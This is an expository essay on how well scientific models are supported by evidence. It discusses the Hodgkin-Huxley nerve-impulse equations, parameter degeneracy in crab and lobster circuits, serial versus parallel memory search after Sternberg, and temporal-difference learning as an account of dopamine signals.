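Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the conductances to the clamp recordings. For each voltage they chose the final value and time constant that best matched the measured curve, then looked for simple formulas that fit the results from several axons. They chose the fourth power for potassium because the conductance rises with a delay but falls without one. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they thought the improvement did not justify the extra complication. For sodium they could have used a single variable with a more complicated equation, but they chose two variables, m and h, because these were easier to apply. Because they had so much freedom in choosing the equations, a good match to the clamp curves was weak evidence for their picture of the particles.

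The predictions were much stronger evidence for the equations. Hodgkin and Huxley kept the formulas fixed, let the voltage vary and calculated what the membrane would do. For a travelling impulse, they had to guess the speed and calculate forward from rest. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards infinity, in one direction if the speed was too low and in the other if it was too high. The voltage returned to rest at only one speed. Using the radius, internal resistance and membrane capacity measured on one fibre, that speed was 18.8 metres per second. The impulse in the same fibre travelled at 21.2 metres per second, so the prediction was about 11 per cent too low.

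| Quantity | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the impulse | 18.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| Threshold for a sudden shock, at 6°C | about 6 mV | about 8 mV |
| Peak conductance of the membrane (thousandths of a siemens per cm²) | 31 to 53 | about 40 |

They also calculated the effect of a strong second shock at several moments after an impulse. The earliest shock produced almost no response and later ones produced progressively larger impulses, much as in a real axon. Less obviously, the calculated membrane fired after its voltage was held 30 millivolts below rest and then released, as real axons do. It fired because the low voltage had lowered n and raised h.

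Physiologists already knew the shape of an impulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not adjust the equations to reproduce it. Doing so would have been very hard, since they usually could not tell in advance how changing one formula would alter the final curve. The model's success goes well beyond fitting data and predicting held-out data, because measurements on a clamped membrane led to correct predictions about an unclamped one.

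Huxley did the calculations on a hand-cranked machine. He estimated the voltage a fraction of a millisecond ahead, worked out the currents, and then corrected the estimate. These steps were part of his method for solving the equations, and the accuracy of the result gives no reason to think that an axon estimates its next voltage and corrects it.

Hodgkin and Huxley reported that their calculated impulses had peaks that were too sharp and a small hump on the way down, and that too little sodium was exchanged across the membrane. They traced most of these errors to the potassium conductance, which rose too early because they had settled for the fourth power. They could not satisfactorily explain why the calculated potassium exchange was too large. They also limited the equations to brief responses in isolated squid axons, which slowly run down because nothing restores the ions.

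Although the equations predicted well, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively imagined for the membrane. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have done as well. They did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, controlled by voltage, were enough to explain the impulse and the other behaviour they had calculated.

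### What biologists found in the gap

Hodgkin and Huxley could at least use their measurements to exclude some mechanisms. One of their earlier ideas was that a negatively charged molecule carried sodium across the membrane. Raising the voltage would first have drawn these carriers from the outside of the membrane to the inside. Because the carriers were negative, this movement would have amounted to a large outward current. An inward current could begin only after carriers had released their sodium inside the fibre and returned. Hodgkin and Huxley found no outward current large enough to fit this idea when they used the voltage clamp.

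Hodgkin and Huxley also used their measurements to estimate the charge on whatever opened the path for ions. A change of only 4 millivolts could raise the sodium conductance by a factor of 2.7. It takes about 25 millivolts to shift the balance of singly charged particles between the two sides of the membrane by that factor, so the moving part had to behave as if it carried about six charges. Moving charges produce a current, but Hodgkin and Huxley could detect none from this movement and concluded that it must be very small compared with the sodium current. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) recounts how physiologists recorded these "gating currents" more than twenty years later, a success for the physical picture as well as the equations. Later measurements put the charge at 12 to 16 units per channel for both sodium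 and potassium, compared with the 1952 figures of 6 and 4.5. The early figures were minimum values, because the method underestimates a charge that moves in several steps.

Ions cross the membrane through channels, which are proteins with a pore. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through a single channel. By 1980 Neher and Fred Sigworth had recorded single sodium channels, each of which is either closed or open and switches between the two at random. Levy (2014) points out in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that adding up several hundred of these recordings gives a smooth curve like the one from a whole cell. The quantity m³h can therefore stand for the proportion of sodium channels that are open, so that a value of 0.17 means 17 per cent of them are open.

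The first sequence of a sodium channel, in 1984, showed four similar sections, each with a segment that carries four to seven positive charges. When experimenters then replaced some of these charges with neutral or negative ones, the channel became less sensitive to voltage, which is good evidence that the segment senses voltage. Potassium channels have four subunits, each with a similar segment. The first crystal structure of a potassium channel, from a bacterium, followed in 1998.

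In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver (2006) calls the match between the equations and the channels imperfect and fortuitous, and the history supports him. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini call the match between the exponent in n⁴ and the four subunits a remarkable prediction. But if Hodgkin and Huxley had cared a little more about the initial delay, they would have published n⁵ or n⁶, which would have predicted better without matching the subunits. The exponent in m³ is a weaker match, since the sodium channel has four sections, though the first three seem to be mainly responsible for opening it.

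Hodgkin and Huxley got other parts of the mechanism wrong. They imagined negative charges moving inwards when the voltage rises, but in real channels positive charges move outwards. Both movements produce a current in the same direction, so they were hard to distinguish using electrical recordings. This is a small case of mimicry, and biologists needed the protein's sequence to resolve it.

The assumption of independent gates also failed. In the equations, each particle has two positions and moves independently of the others. If that were right, the gating current would start at full size and decay along a single exponential curve, but the recorded currents take time to rise and have several components as they decay. When the voltage returns to rest, m³ should also shrink three times as fast as m, so the sodium current should disappear three times as fast as the gating current, but the two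 take about the same time. From recordings of one well-studied potassium channel, physiologists inferred that each of its four sensors passes through at least three positions. The sensors move mostly independently for much of the way, but the last step, which opens the channel, is strongly cooperative. An impulse calculated with independent gates still looks right, so physiologists who had recorded only impulses would have had little chance of finding this error.

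The idea of a blocking particle has more experimental support. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, describes a 1973 experiment in which Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas applied an enzyme inside the axon and removed the blocking of sodium while leaving the opening intact. Opening and blocking are therefore separable, as the separate variables m and h imply. But the equation for h also assumes that the blocking part responds to voltage in its own right, which it does not.

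### Did the equations explain the impulse?

Philosophers agree that the equations predict well but disagree about whether they explained the impulse in 1952 or only described it. Craver holds that they only described it, because prediction is not enough for explanation. A barometer predicts the weather without explaining it, and Ptolemy's epicycles predict the directions of planets without explaining their motion. In his view m, h and n likewise fit the observations without showing how the membrane changes its permeability. He thinks Hodgkin and Huxley had at most a sketch of the mechanism, and that their particles were a "how-possibly" account, meaning a guess at parts that could produce the effect. The difference matters to him because someone who knows the mechanism can say what will happen under a wider range of changes, and so has more control.

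Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, generalised this into a requirement called model-to-mechanism mapping. Under this requirement, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisation in the mechanism behind it, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

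The 1952 model met the requirement only in part. The voltage, the membrane's capacity, the equilibrium potentials and the separate sodium and potassium currents all corresponded to things that experimenters could measure or change. Only m, h and n lacked known counterparts, so the comparison with Ptolemy fits the gates but not the equation as a whole. Ptolemy's model worked for the Moon's direction but failed for its apparent size, whereas the membrane equation did well on conductance, speed and ion flow, none of which Hodgkin and Huxley had used to adjust it.

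Marcel Weber replied in *Causes without Mechanisms* (2008) that neither the curve fitting nor the false assumptions about particles affected the model's power to explain, because its generalisations continue to hold under interventions and its parts can be changed separately. For example, the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium current. A physiologist who doesn't know the shape of a sodium channel can still predict the effect by setting g_Na to zero in the equation, which makes the impulse disappear, as it does in the axon.

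Levy argues that leaving out the molecules was an achievement. On this reading, the model treats the membrane as many gates that open and close separately, and shows how their sum produces an impulse. Single-channel recordings confirmed this abstraction without any knowledge of the channels' structure. Hodgkin and Huxley also had some evidence for it, since warming the axon changed how fast the conductance rose but had little effect on its maximum, as one would expect if heat speeds up the gates without adding any. The cooperation between sensors is compatible with Levy's account, because it happens inside a single channel and the account only needs different channels to act independently of one another. But it shows that the equations also contain an idealisation, since they treat the particles at each site as independent.

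Pence takes a middle position. A model that yields a false prediction about an intervention, as this one did about the voltage dependence of blocking, must include causal claims, so it is more than a summary of data. Pence also reads the famous warning more narrowly than Craver does, as an admission that the evidence could not yet decide between two types of equation. In his Nobel lecture, Huxley called the equations a first approximation to the molecular mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with Levy's claim that they had a different aim. Pence concludes that Hodgkin and Huxley explained the impulse as a pattern of voltage and current but only roughly sketched its biochemistry.

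In December 2025 Singam and Saraswat, in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, sided with Craver, arguing that the equations lack details that people would need to manipulate and control the impulse. How much detail they need depends on the manipulation. A chemist who wants a drug that binds to the voltage sensor needs the structure of the protein, while a physiologist who wants to know the effect of halving the sodium in the sea water can use the equations alone. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, opposes the idea that every explanation in neuroscience must meet the mapping requirement, and Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, presents computational models that are hard to reconcile with it.

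We can judge each part of the model by where its evidence came from, without settling whether the model "explains" anything. Belief in separate sodium and potassium currents was justified in 1952, because experimenters had changed one and observed the other. The evidence for particles that moved in groups of three and four was little more than the shape of some curves, and Hodgkin and Huxley were right not to rely on it.

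### Many settings, one rhythm

Modellers have since extended the equation to many other nerve cells by adding terms for other channels. Even if every term corresponds to a real channel, the numbers in front of the terms may be wrong for a given animal. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed how large this problem is. They studied a small circuit that drives a regular three-part rhythm in the stomach of lobsters and crabs. They simulated more than 20 million versions of it, each with three model cells, varying the amount of each channel and the strength of the connections. About 2 per cent of the versions, more than 400,000, produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters. Some of these had almost indistinguishable activity despite very different channel amounts and connection strengths.

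Biologists call this degeneracy. It differs from the mimicry between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's models because the equations stay the same and only the settings vary. It also occurs in real cells. David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder reported in 2006 that the conductances of the same identifiable cell can differ two- to fourfold between crabs. Averaging across animals may make matters worse. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues averaged the conductances of model cells that all behaved the same way and found that the resulting cell behaved differently.

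Newer methods describe the problem better but do not remove it. In 2020 Pedro Gonçalves and colleagues trained a neural network to find all the settings of a 31-parameter version of the stomach circuit that fit a recording. They found a continuous path between two very different settings along which the rhythm hardly changed, while a much shorter step in another direction destroyed it. In 2025 Michael Deistler and colleagues published Jaxley, a simulator that calculates how each parameter affects the result and can adjust up to 100,000 of them at once. A modeller can now find a good setting much faster, but that is not evidence that the animal uses the same one. Whole-brain simulations usually avoid fitting so many parameters by using far simpler spiking neurons, which leave out most of the channels.

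Disturbing a circuit can distinguish some of the settings that produce the same normal rhythm. Crab circuits keep their rhythm over a wide range of temperatures, but when experimenters heat them further, they break down differently in different animals. Blocking one type of channel can also reveal differences, since a cell that relies heavily on that channel will be disrupted more than one that produces the same rhythm using others. Predicting how a particular animal will respond to a drug therefore requires recordings of that animal under some disturbance, because too many settings would match its normal rhythm perfectly.

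## Searching short-term memory: two mechanisms that predict the same behaviour

Physiologists can block one kind of channel in a crab's nerve cell and see what happens to the rhythm, but psychologists who study memory usually have only people's answers and response times. *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) used response times to infer the steps by which people search a short list they have just memorised. Within a few years, other psychologists had shown that a search with different steps could produce exactly the same times.

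### Thirty-eight milliseconds per digit

Eight students each saw lists of one to six digits, one digit at a time. Two seconds after the end of a list came a warning signal and then a test digit. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not. The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so the interesting measurement was the time they took. On average it rose along a nearly straight line:

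response time ≈ 397 + 38 × (number of digits in the list), in milliseconds

A student took about 435 milliseconds to respond with one digit in memory and 625 with six, an increase of 38 milliseconds for each extra digit. In a second experiment, six other students kept the same list for well over a hundred trials, and the increase per digit was again 38 milliseconds.

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at about 38 milliseconds per comparison. The other 397 milliseconds of the response time cover everything that does not depend on the list, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever.

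The search also seemed to be exhaustive, continuing to the end of the list even after a match. If people had stopped at a match, they would have made four comparisons before answering no to a list of four digits, but only two and a half, on average, before answering yes. Response time would then have risen half as steeply with list length for yes answers as for no answers. But for lists of two to six digits, the two slopes differed by only 3.1 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3.2.

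A programmer could write this search as a loop that compares the test digit with each stored digit, sets a marker if two of them match, and reads the marker only at the end. Most programmers would stop the loop at the first match, so the result was surprising. Sternberg did not mention programs, but he suggested that reading the marker might be slow and interrupt the scan. Checking it after every comparison could then take longer than finishing the list.

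Sternberg also considered a parallel search, in which all the comparisons start at once. If the time each comparison takes varies, the search ends only when the slowest one finishes, and the slowest of six usually takes longer than the slowest of two. A parallel search can therefore take longer for longer lists, but each extra digit adds less time than the one before. Sternberg calculated the steepest rise in response time that such a search could produce if the comparisons did not affect one another, and the measured rise was steeper. The calculation did not cover comparisons that slow one another down.

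### The same times from a parallel search

Between 1969 and 1977, several psychologists explored that gap. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) reviews their work, including his own proofs that large classes of serial and parallel models can mimic each other's predictions. A case with two digits shows how.

Suppose the time for one comparison follows an exponential distribution with rate v. An unfinished comparison is then equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has been running. The average time is 1/v, so if the average is 38 milliseconds, v is 1/38 per millisecond.

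In the serial search, the first comparison finishes at some moment s and the second takes the remaining time, t − s. Adding up over every possible s gives the probability density for finishing both at time t:

f(t) = ∫₀ᵗ v e^(−vs) × v e^(−v(t−s)) ds = v² t e^(−vt)

In the parallel search, both comparisons start together and share the total rate v, so each runs at v/2. The probability that neither has finished by time t is

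e^(−vt/2) × e^(−vt/2) = e^(−vt)

which is also the probability that a single comparison running at the full rate v has not finished. The first finish therefore comes at the same times as in the serial search. The remaining comparison now gets the whole rate v, and the time it has already spent makes no difference, so it needs a further exponential time with rate v. These are the same two stages as before, and they give the same f(t). Both searches take 76 milliseconds on average, and both have a 59 per cent chance of finishing within that time.

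The argument extends to longer lists. If each of k unfinished comparisons runs at rate v/k, the total rate at which they finish is always v. The table gives average search times in milliseconds, assuming that a comparison running alone takes 38 ms.

| Digits | One at a time | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity | All at once, without slowing one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
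| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |
| 6 | 228 | 228 | 93 |

Sternberg's measurements rule out the search in the last column but cannot distinguish the first two. More trials would not help, because those two searches have the same distribution of times, not only the same average. Equal slopes for yes and no answers do not distinguish them either, since a parallel search that waits for every comparison to finish also produces equal slopes.

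The exponential distribution makes the algebra exact at every stage, but the total time would match without it. Filling two buckets from one tap takes the same time whether they are filled in turn or together, as long as all the water goes to the other bucket once one is full.

A rising straight line therefore shows mainly that the search has limited capacity. A flat line would have been more informative, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up in proportion to the list's length. Yet many researchers continued to treat a rising line as a sign of serial search, often because they thought that explanation was simpler. Townsend objected that an untested convention soon becomes accepted as fact: "The 'as if serial' becomes 'the serial.'" He also doubted that the serial explanation was always simpler. When practice flattens the line, it may be simpler to suppose that a parallel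 search has gained capacity than that people have switched from serial to parallel search.

### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a model can match a person. A model and a person are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The two shop tills that reach 42 by different methods are only weakly equivalent.

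Pylyshyn thought that a model has to be strongly equivalent to a person to explain how the person thinks. He treated response times as one source of evidence for this, since problems that take more steps should take longer. Research on decisions uses response times in a similar way. *Analyzing response times to understand decision processes* (Gaissmaier, Fific and Rieskamp, 2011) deals with models that predict the same behaviour by completely different mechanisms. But in memory search, the rival models predict the same response times as well as the same answers. They are still different algorithms, and Townsend points out that a parallel machine works differently from a serial one even when the same mathematics can describe both.

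The American psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that the problem is general. Psychologists were then disputing whether people imagine a scene by means of something like a picture or something like a set of sentences. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had found that people who memorised a map of an island took longer to shift their attention between places that were farther apart on it, as if they were scanning a picture. Anderson replied that a theory with sentences could always predict the same behaviour. Let g be a process that changes one mental picture into another, for example by rotating it, and let f translate a picture into a description without losing anything. A rival theory can store only the description d and apply the process

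g*(d) = f(g(f⁻¹(d)))

which translates the description back into a picture, rotates it, and translates the result into a new description. The rival never needs an actual picture, because a program can do the whole job on lists of coordinates. A quarter turn anticlockwise, for instance, moves a corner from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). If people take longer over larger rotations, the program can change the coordinates in many small steps. Anderson concluded that behaviour can test a representation only together with the processes that act on it, and that deciding between pictures and sentences might require physiological evidence.

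In 1979, Frederick Hayes-Roth objected that translation takes time and processing, so the rival need not match the original once these are counted. Pylyshyn objected that year that the rival depends on the original, because nobody could construct g* without already having g. He also thought that a theorist who sets the time of each step by hand to match the data has explained nothing. He argued that the times should follow from a fixed set of basic operations that the theory uses for every task. Anderson answered both the same year and did not change his conclusion.

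Pylyshyn's demand is reasonable, but it is hard to apply while nobody knows what the brain's basic operations are or how long they take. He advised changing the task. He suspected that people took longer over distant places on the imagined map because they knew that real journeys take longer and were acting this out. When he asked for the compass direction from one imagined place to another, response times no longer depended on distance. A defender of the picture theory can add another process to explain this result, so it does not refute Anderson's algebra, but each addition makes the theory less convincing.

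The two mechanisms for searching memory are harder to dismiss as a trick than Anderson's rival theory, because neither contains a translation of the other and many psychologists find a mind with limited capacity as plausible as one that works through a list.

### Breaking the tie

Townsend describes six methods for telling serial from parallel processing and recommends combining them, because each rests on its own assumptions. One method uses a list of two items and varies the difficulty of each comparison separately. Suppose an easy comparison takes 30 milliseconds and a hard one takes 50. A serial search takes 60 milliseconds with two easy items, 80 with one hard item and 100 with two, so each hard item adds 20. A parallel search in which the comparisons do not affect each other takes 30, 50 and 50, so the second hard item adds nothing. If comparison times vary randomly, the second hard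 item adds some time, but less than the first.

Experimenters in Belgrade tried this with five people, who memorised two nonsense syllables and then judged whether a third was one of them. A memorised syllable that sounded like the test syllable was harder to reject. The analysis used only trials where the correct answer was no, since these require a search of the whole list. One person's times had the serial pattern throughout, and another's had the parallel pattern. The other three people's times had the serial pattern when the test syllable came after 0.7 seconds and the parallel pattern when it came after 2 seconds. At 2 seconds, the delay Sternberg had also used, four of the five people seemed to search in parallel. An average over all five would have hidden these differences and suggested a serial search.

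The method is better at refuting a serial search than at confirming one. Making the second bucket larger adds the same filling time whether the buckets fill one after the other or together from a split hose. The capacity-sharing search in the worked example therefore also produces the serial pattern, as the algebra shows. So the Belgrade results are good evidence that some people did not search one item at a time, but they do not show that the others did.

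Experimenters use response deadlines to examine a search before it has finished. They signal the person to answer at once, vary the timing of the signal, and plot accuracy against the time available. Reyes and Sackur (2018), in *Introspection during short-term memory scanning*, report that Brian McElree and Barbara Dosher found in 1989 that people retrieved every item in a list of a given length at the same speed, except the last, which they retrieved faster. Reyes and Sackur add that most researchers now think people have access to all the items at once in this task. An exhaustive scan could also account for the equal speeds, because it finishes at the same moment wherever the matching item is in the list, but the faster retrieval of the last item is harder to explain with such a scan.

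Sternberg has not accepted this consensus. Fifty years after his first experiment, he argued that many of the contrary results came from tasks that differed from his own, for example by presenting the test item almost immediately after the list. Critics had also claimed that a person's fastest answers hardly slow down as the list grows, whereas under his model even the fastest scan of six items should take longer than the fastest scan of three. Sternberg pointed out that the graphs they relied on came from one person and grouped the times into 50-millisecond blocks, which is too coarse to settle the matter.

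Error patterns can also help distinguish serial from parallel searches. Interrupting a serial search should leave at most one item half processed, so the person searching should confuse at most one item with something similar. A parallel search can leave several items half processed. Townsend found signs of this in an experiment in which people reported briefly displayed letters, but the analysis had not subtracted the one confusion that a serial search allows. A search that switches rapidly between items would also leave several half processed.

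Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people think aloud while solving logic and arithmetic puzzles, and compared what they said with the steps of a program. This method works for steps that last seconds, but it cannot work for a memory search that covers 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as silent speech. Reyes and Sackur asked for a less detailed report. In their first experiment, 18 people decided which of two letters had come later in a list and then rated how many letters they had scanned. Earlier work suggests that people do this task by searching serially from the end of the list. As expected, the ratings were lower for letters near the end, but response times accounted for 68 per cent of the effect, so people may have been judging largely by how long they had taken.

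Brain recordings have not settled the question either. In 1995 John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed that the brain holds a list by reactivating its items in turn, one in each cycle of a fast rhythm. A cycle lasts roughly 25 milliseconds, close to Sternberg's 38 milliseconds per item. But measurements of these rhythms are very sensitive to noise, and even a clear recording of items becoming active in turn would not show that the brain also compares them in turn.

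People may also search in different ways. In Sternberg's first experiment, the students had to recall the whole list after each answer, and Corbin and Marquer (2008), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, examined whether this requirement matters. *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) reports an exhaustive search only in some people, and only when they also had to recall the list. Others stopped at the match, or answered in a way that fits a parallel search with limited resources. The recall requirement cannot fully explain Sternberg's results, because his second experiment did not include it and still produced equal slopes. But the evidence no longer supports a single procedure that everyone uses.

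### How much a good fit proves

Sternberg's straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in average response times. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue that psychologists give such figures too much weight. A good fit alone does not show how flexible the theory is, how precise the data are, or whether the theory could have fitted any other plausible result equally well. They recommend identifying which results a theory rules out, then checking whether the data are precise enough to exclude those results.

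Sternberg's theory does well by this standard. It rules out a flat line, a curve, and a yes line half as steep as the no line. If the yes line had been half as steep, the slopes would have differed by roughly 20 milliseconds per digit. He measured a difference of 3.1, with a standard error of 3.2. If the standard error had been 20, the same 3.1 would have fitted an exhaustive search and a self-terminating one about equally well. A parallel search does worse if the modeller can vary its capacity freely with the length of the list, because it could then fit a flat line, a curve or a rising straight line. But if the modeller fixes the total capacity in advance, the parallel search rules out the same results as the serial one, and the straight line supports both equally.

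Roberts and Pashler's test therefore protects against theories that could fit any result, but it cannot distinguish between two strict theories that predict the same behaviour. To do that, researchers have to find a measurement for which the theories predict different results. Modellers who compare neural networks with brains face the same problem when they check whether their methods can identify a network whose design they already know.

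Roberts and Pashler also wrote that they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin with good fits but not end with them. A theory that cannot fit the data is not worth testing further, and researchers can use good fits to decide which theories to test next. Memory search gives some support to both sides. Sternberg's fit eliminated the simplest parallel theories and prompted decades of better experiments, but the evidence that some people search in parallel came from changing the difficulty of individual comparisons, which his first experiments had not done.

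## Dopamine and reward prediction error: an algorithm matched to a brain signal

Two algorithms predict the same response times in memory search, and psychologists cannot directly observe either at work. Researchers who study reward have a brain signal to compare with an algorithm. In the 1990s they noticed that the firing of dopamine neurons changes much as the reward prediction error does, the central quantity in an algorithm that computer scientists were already using. Dopamine neurons are a small population of cells in the midbrain that release dopamine in many other parts of the brain. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. The match has held up in many experiments, but since 2022 a rival account has explained much of the same evidence.

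### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light and the same food follows, the animal learns almost nothing about the sound. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called blocking, in rats in the late 1960s. Pairing a sound with food is therefore not enough for learning, apparently because the light already predicts the food, so its arrival is no surprise. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in which each trial changes a prediction in proportion to its error. Their model treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot place an error at a particular moment within the trial.

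Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limit in the 1980s with temporal-difference learning. In the form that Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, applied to dopamine, the error at moment t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at that moment, V(t) is the current prediction of all the reward still to come, and V(t + 1) is the prediction one moment later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner corrects V(t) by a fraction of the error, and this fraction is called the learning rate. It can do this at every moment, without waiting for the trial to end.

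Suppose a cue appears without warning and a reward of 1 follows it. The learning rate is 0.2, and there is no discounting. The experimenter withholds the reward on the fourth trial.

| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error at the time of reward | Value of the cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 4 (no reward) | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.39 |

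On the first trial the cue predicts nothing, so the whole reward is an error, and the learner raises the cue's value by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and on the third it is 0.64. On the fourth trial the cue predicts 0.49, so getting nothing produces an error of −0.49. The cue also produces an error when it appears, because the prediction jumps from zero to the cue's value. After 20 rewarded trials the error at the cue would be 0.99 and the error at the reward 0.01.

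This example treats the wait for the reward as a single step. To represent the length of the wait, Schultz and colleagues gave every moment after the cue its own adjustable value, though they admitted that virtually nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of a stimulus over time like this. With one extra moment between the cue and the reward, the error reaches only that middle moment on the second trial, and an error of 0.04 first appears at the cue on the third. The model therefore predicts that the error will move gradually back from the reward to the cue over many trials.

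### Recordings, blocking and stimulation

In the experiments that Schultz and colleagues reviewed, a monkey touched a lever after a small light came on and then received a drop of juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Juice that arrived half a second early or late made them fire again. These responses appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons.

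Schultz had been publishing the recordings since 1986, so the shift in the cells' response from juice to light was already known when the algorithm was found to fit it. But Sutton and Barto had developed the algorithm without reference to dopamine, and nobody had adjusted it to make its error match the cells' firing.

*Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) reports a harder test, called blocking. Monkeys first learned that juice followed picture A and that nothing followed picture B. They then saw A with a new picture X, and B with a new picture Y, and got juice equally often after both pairs. Because A already predicted the juice, only the juice after B and Y was a surprise. Dopamine neurons should therefore have responded mainly to Y if their learning depended on prediction errors, but equally to X and Y if they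 simply learned which pictures came before juice.

When the monkeys saw each new picture alone, they licked in anticipation for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 after X. Of 85 neurons, 39 responded to Y but not to X, 16 responded to both, and none responded only to X. Leaving out the juice reduced the activity of 30 of the neurons after Y but only one after X. The monkeys had looked at both pictures, so they had not overlooked X. Most of the 16 neurons that responded to both had also responded to B before juice had followed it, so their response to X may reflect its resemblance to other pictures.

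Recordings alone cannot show that these bursts cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* using optogenetics, a method that makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that experimenters can activate them through an optical fibre. Rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar water, then received the same sugar water after the sound and a lamp were presented together. Normally, what rats have learned about the sound blocks learning about the lamp. The researchers activated dopamine neurons for one second at each delivery, when they would usually have been quiet, to imitate a prediction error.

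On the first test with the lamp alone, these rats went to the sugar port more than two control groups, one that lacked the light-sensitive cells and one that had received the same stimulation between trials. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the sugar with plain water. Rats that received stimulation with the water kept responding to the cue, and they were still faster to reach the port the next day, when there was no stimulation. The stimulation did not make rats prefer one flavour of sugar water to another, so it probably did not work by making the reward more attractive.

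This evidence is stronger than a good fit to response times. The algorithm came from another field, it extended to a kind of data its inventors had not considered, and an intervention had roughly the effect the algorithm implies. However, Sutton and Barto had drawn on studies of animal learning, so the algorithm's agreement with animals' behaviour is less impressive than its agreement with the activity of single cells. The University of Basel's *From Models to Theories* places the dopamine hypothesis alongside what the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer called the tools-to-theories heuristic, in which scientists turn a method they find useful into a theory of the mind.

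The intervention also does not establish what the animals learn. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) activated dopamine neurons while rats learned how events were related, with and without reward. The rats associated the cues with the particular events that followed. The cues did not acquire value of their own, although the simplest version of the algorithm implies that they would.

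### Signals that do not fit

The 1997 review already mentioned an exception. Under the simple algorithm, a neutral cue has no value and should produce no error. Yet dopamine neurons responded to new stimuli that had never come before a reward, though usually for only a few presentations. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found the same pattern in mice when they measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, part of the striatum, which receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. In 2002 Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed that novelty acts as a small reward, which would give the animal a reason to explore.

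Some dopamine neurons respond to how important an event is rather than how good it is. In 2009 Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka found neurons in monkeys that fired at signs of an unpleasant puff of air as well as at signs of juice. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) also describes neurons that follow an animal's movements, and learning that involves dopamine but no reward. The paper observes that dopamine signals mostly conform to the simple model in tasks that the model can solve, so testing it only on those tasks would not reveal where it fails.

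In 2013, Mark Howe and colleagues found that dopamine in the striatum rises steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, although a predicted reward should produce no error along the way. Samuel Gershman replied in 2014 that such a ramp follows if the animal's sense of its distance from the goal is distorted, so that value climbs ever more steeply. For example, with no discounting, values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at successive steps give errors of 1, 2 and 4.

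HyungGoo Kim and colleagues tested Gershman's proposal in a study published in 2020. When they suddenly moved mice closer to the goal on a virtual track, dopamine rose briefly and fell back, as expected if it signals changes in value. If it signaled value itself, it would have stayed high. But Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trial itself, and any explanation of the ramps has to account for this.

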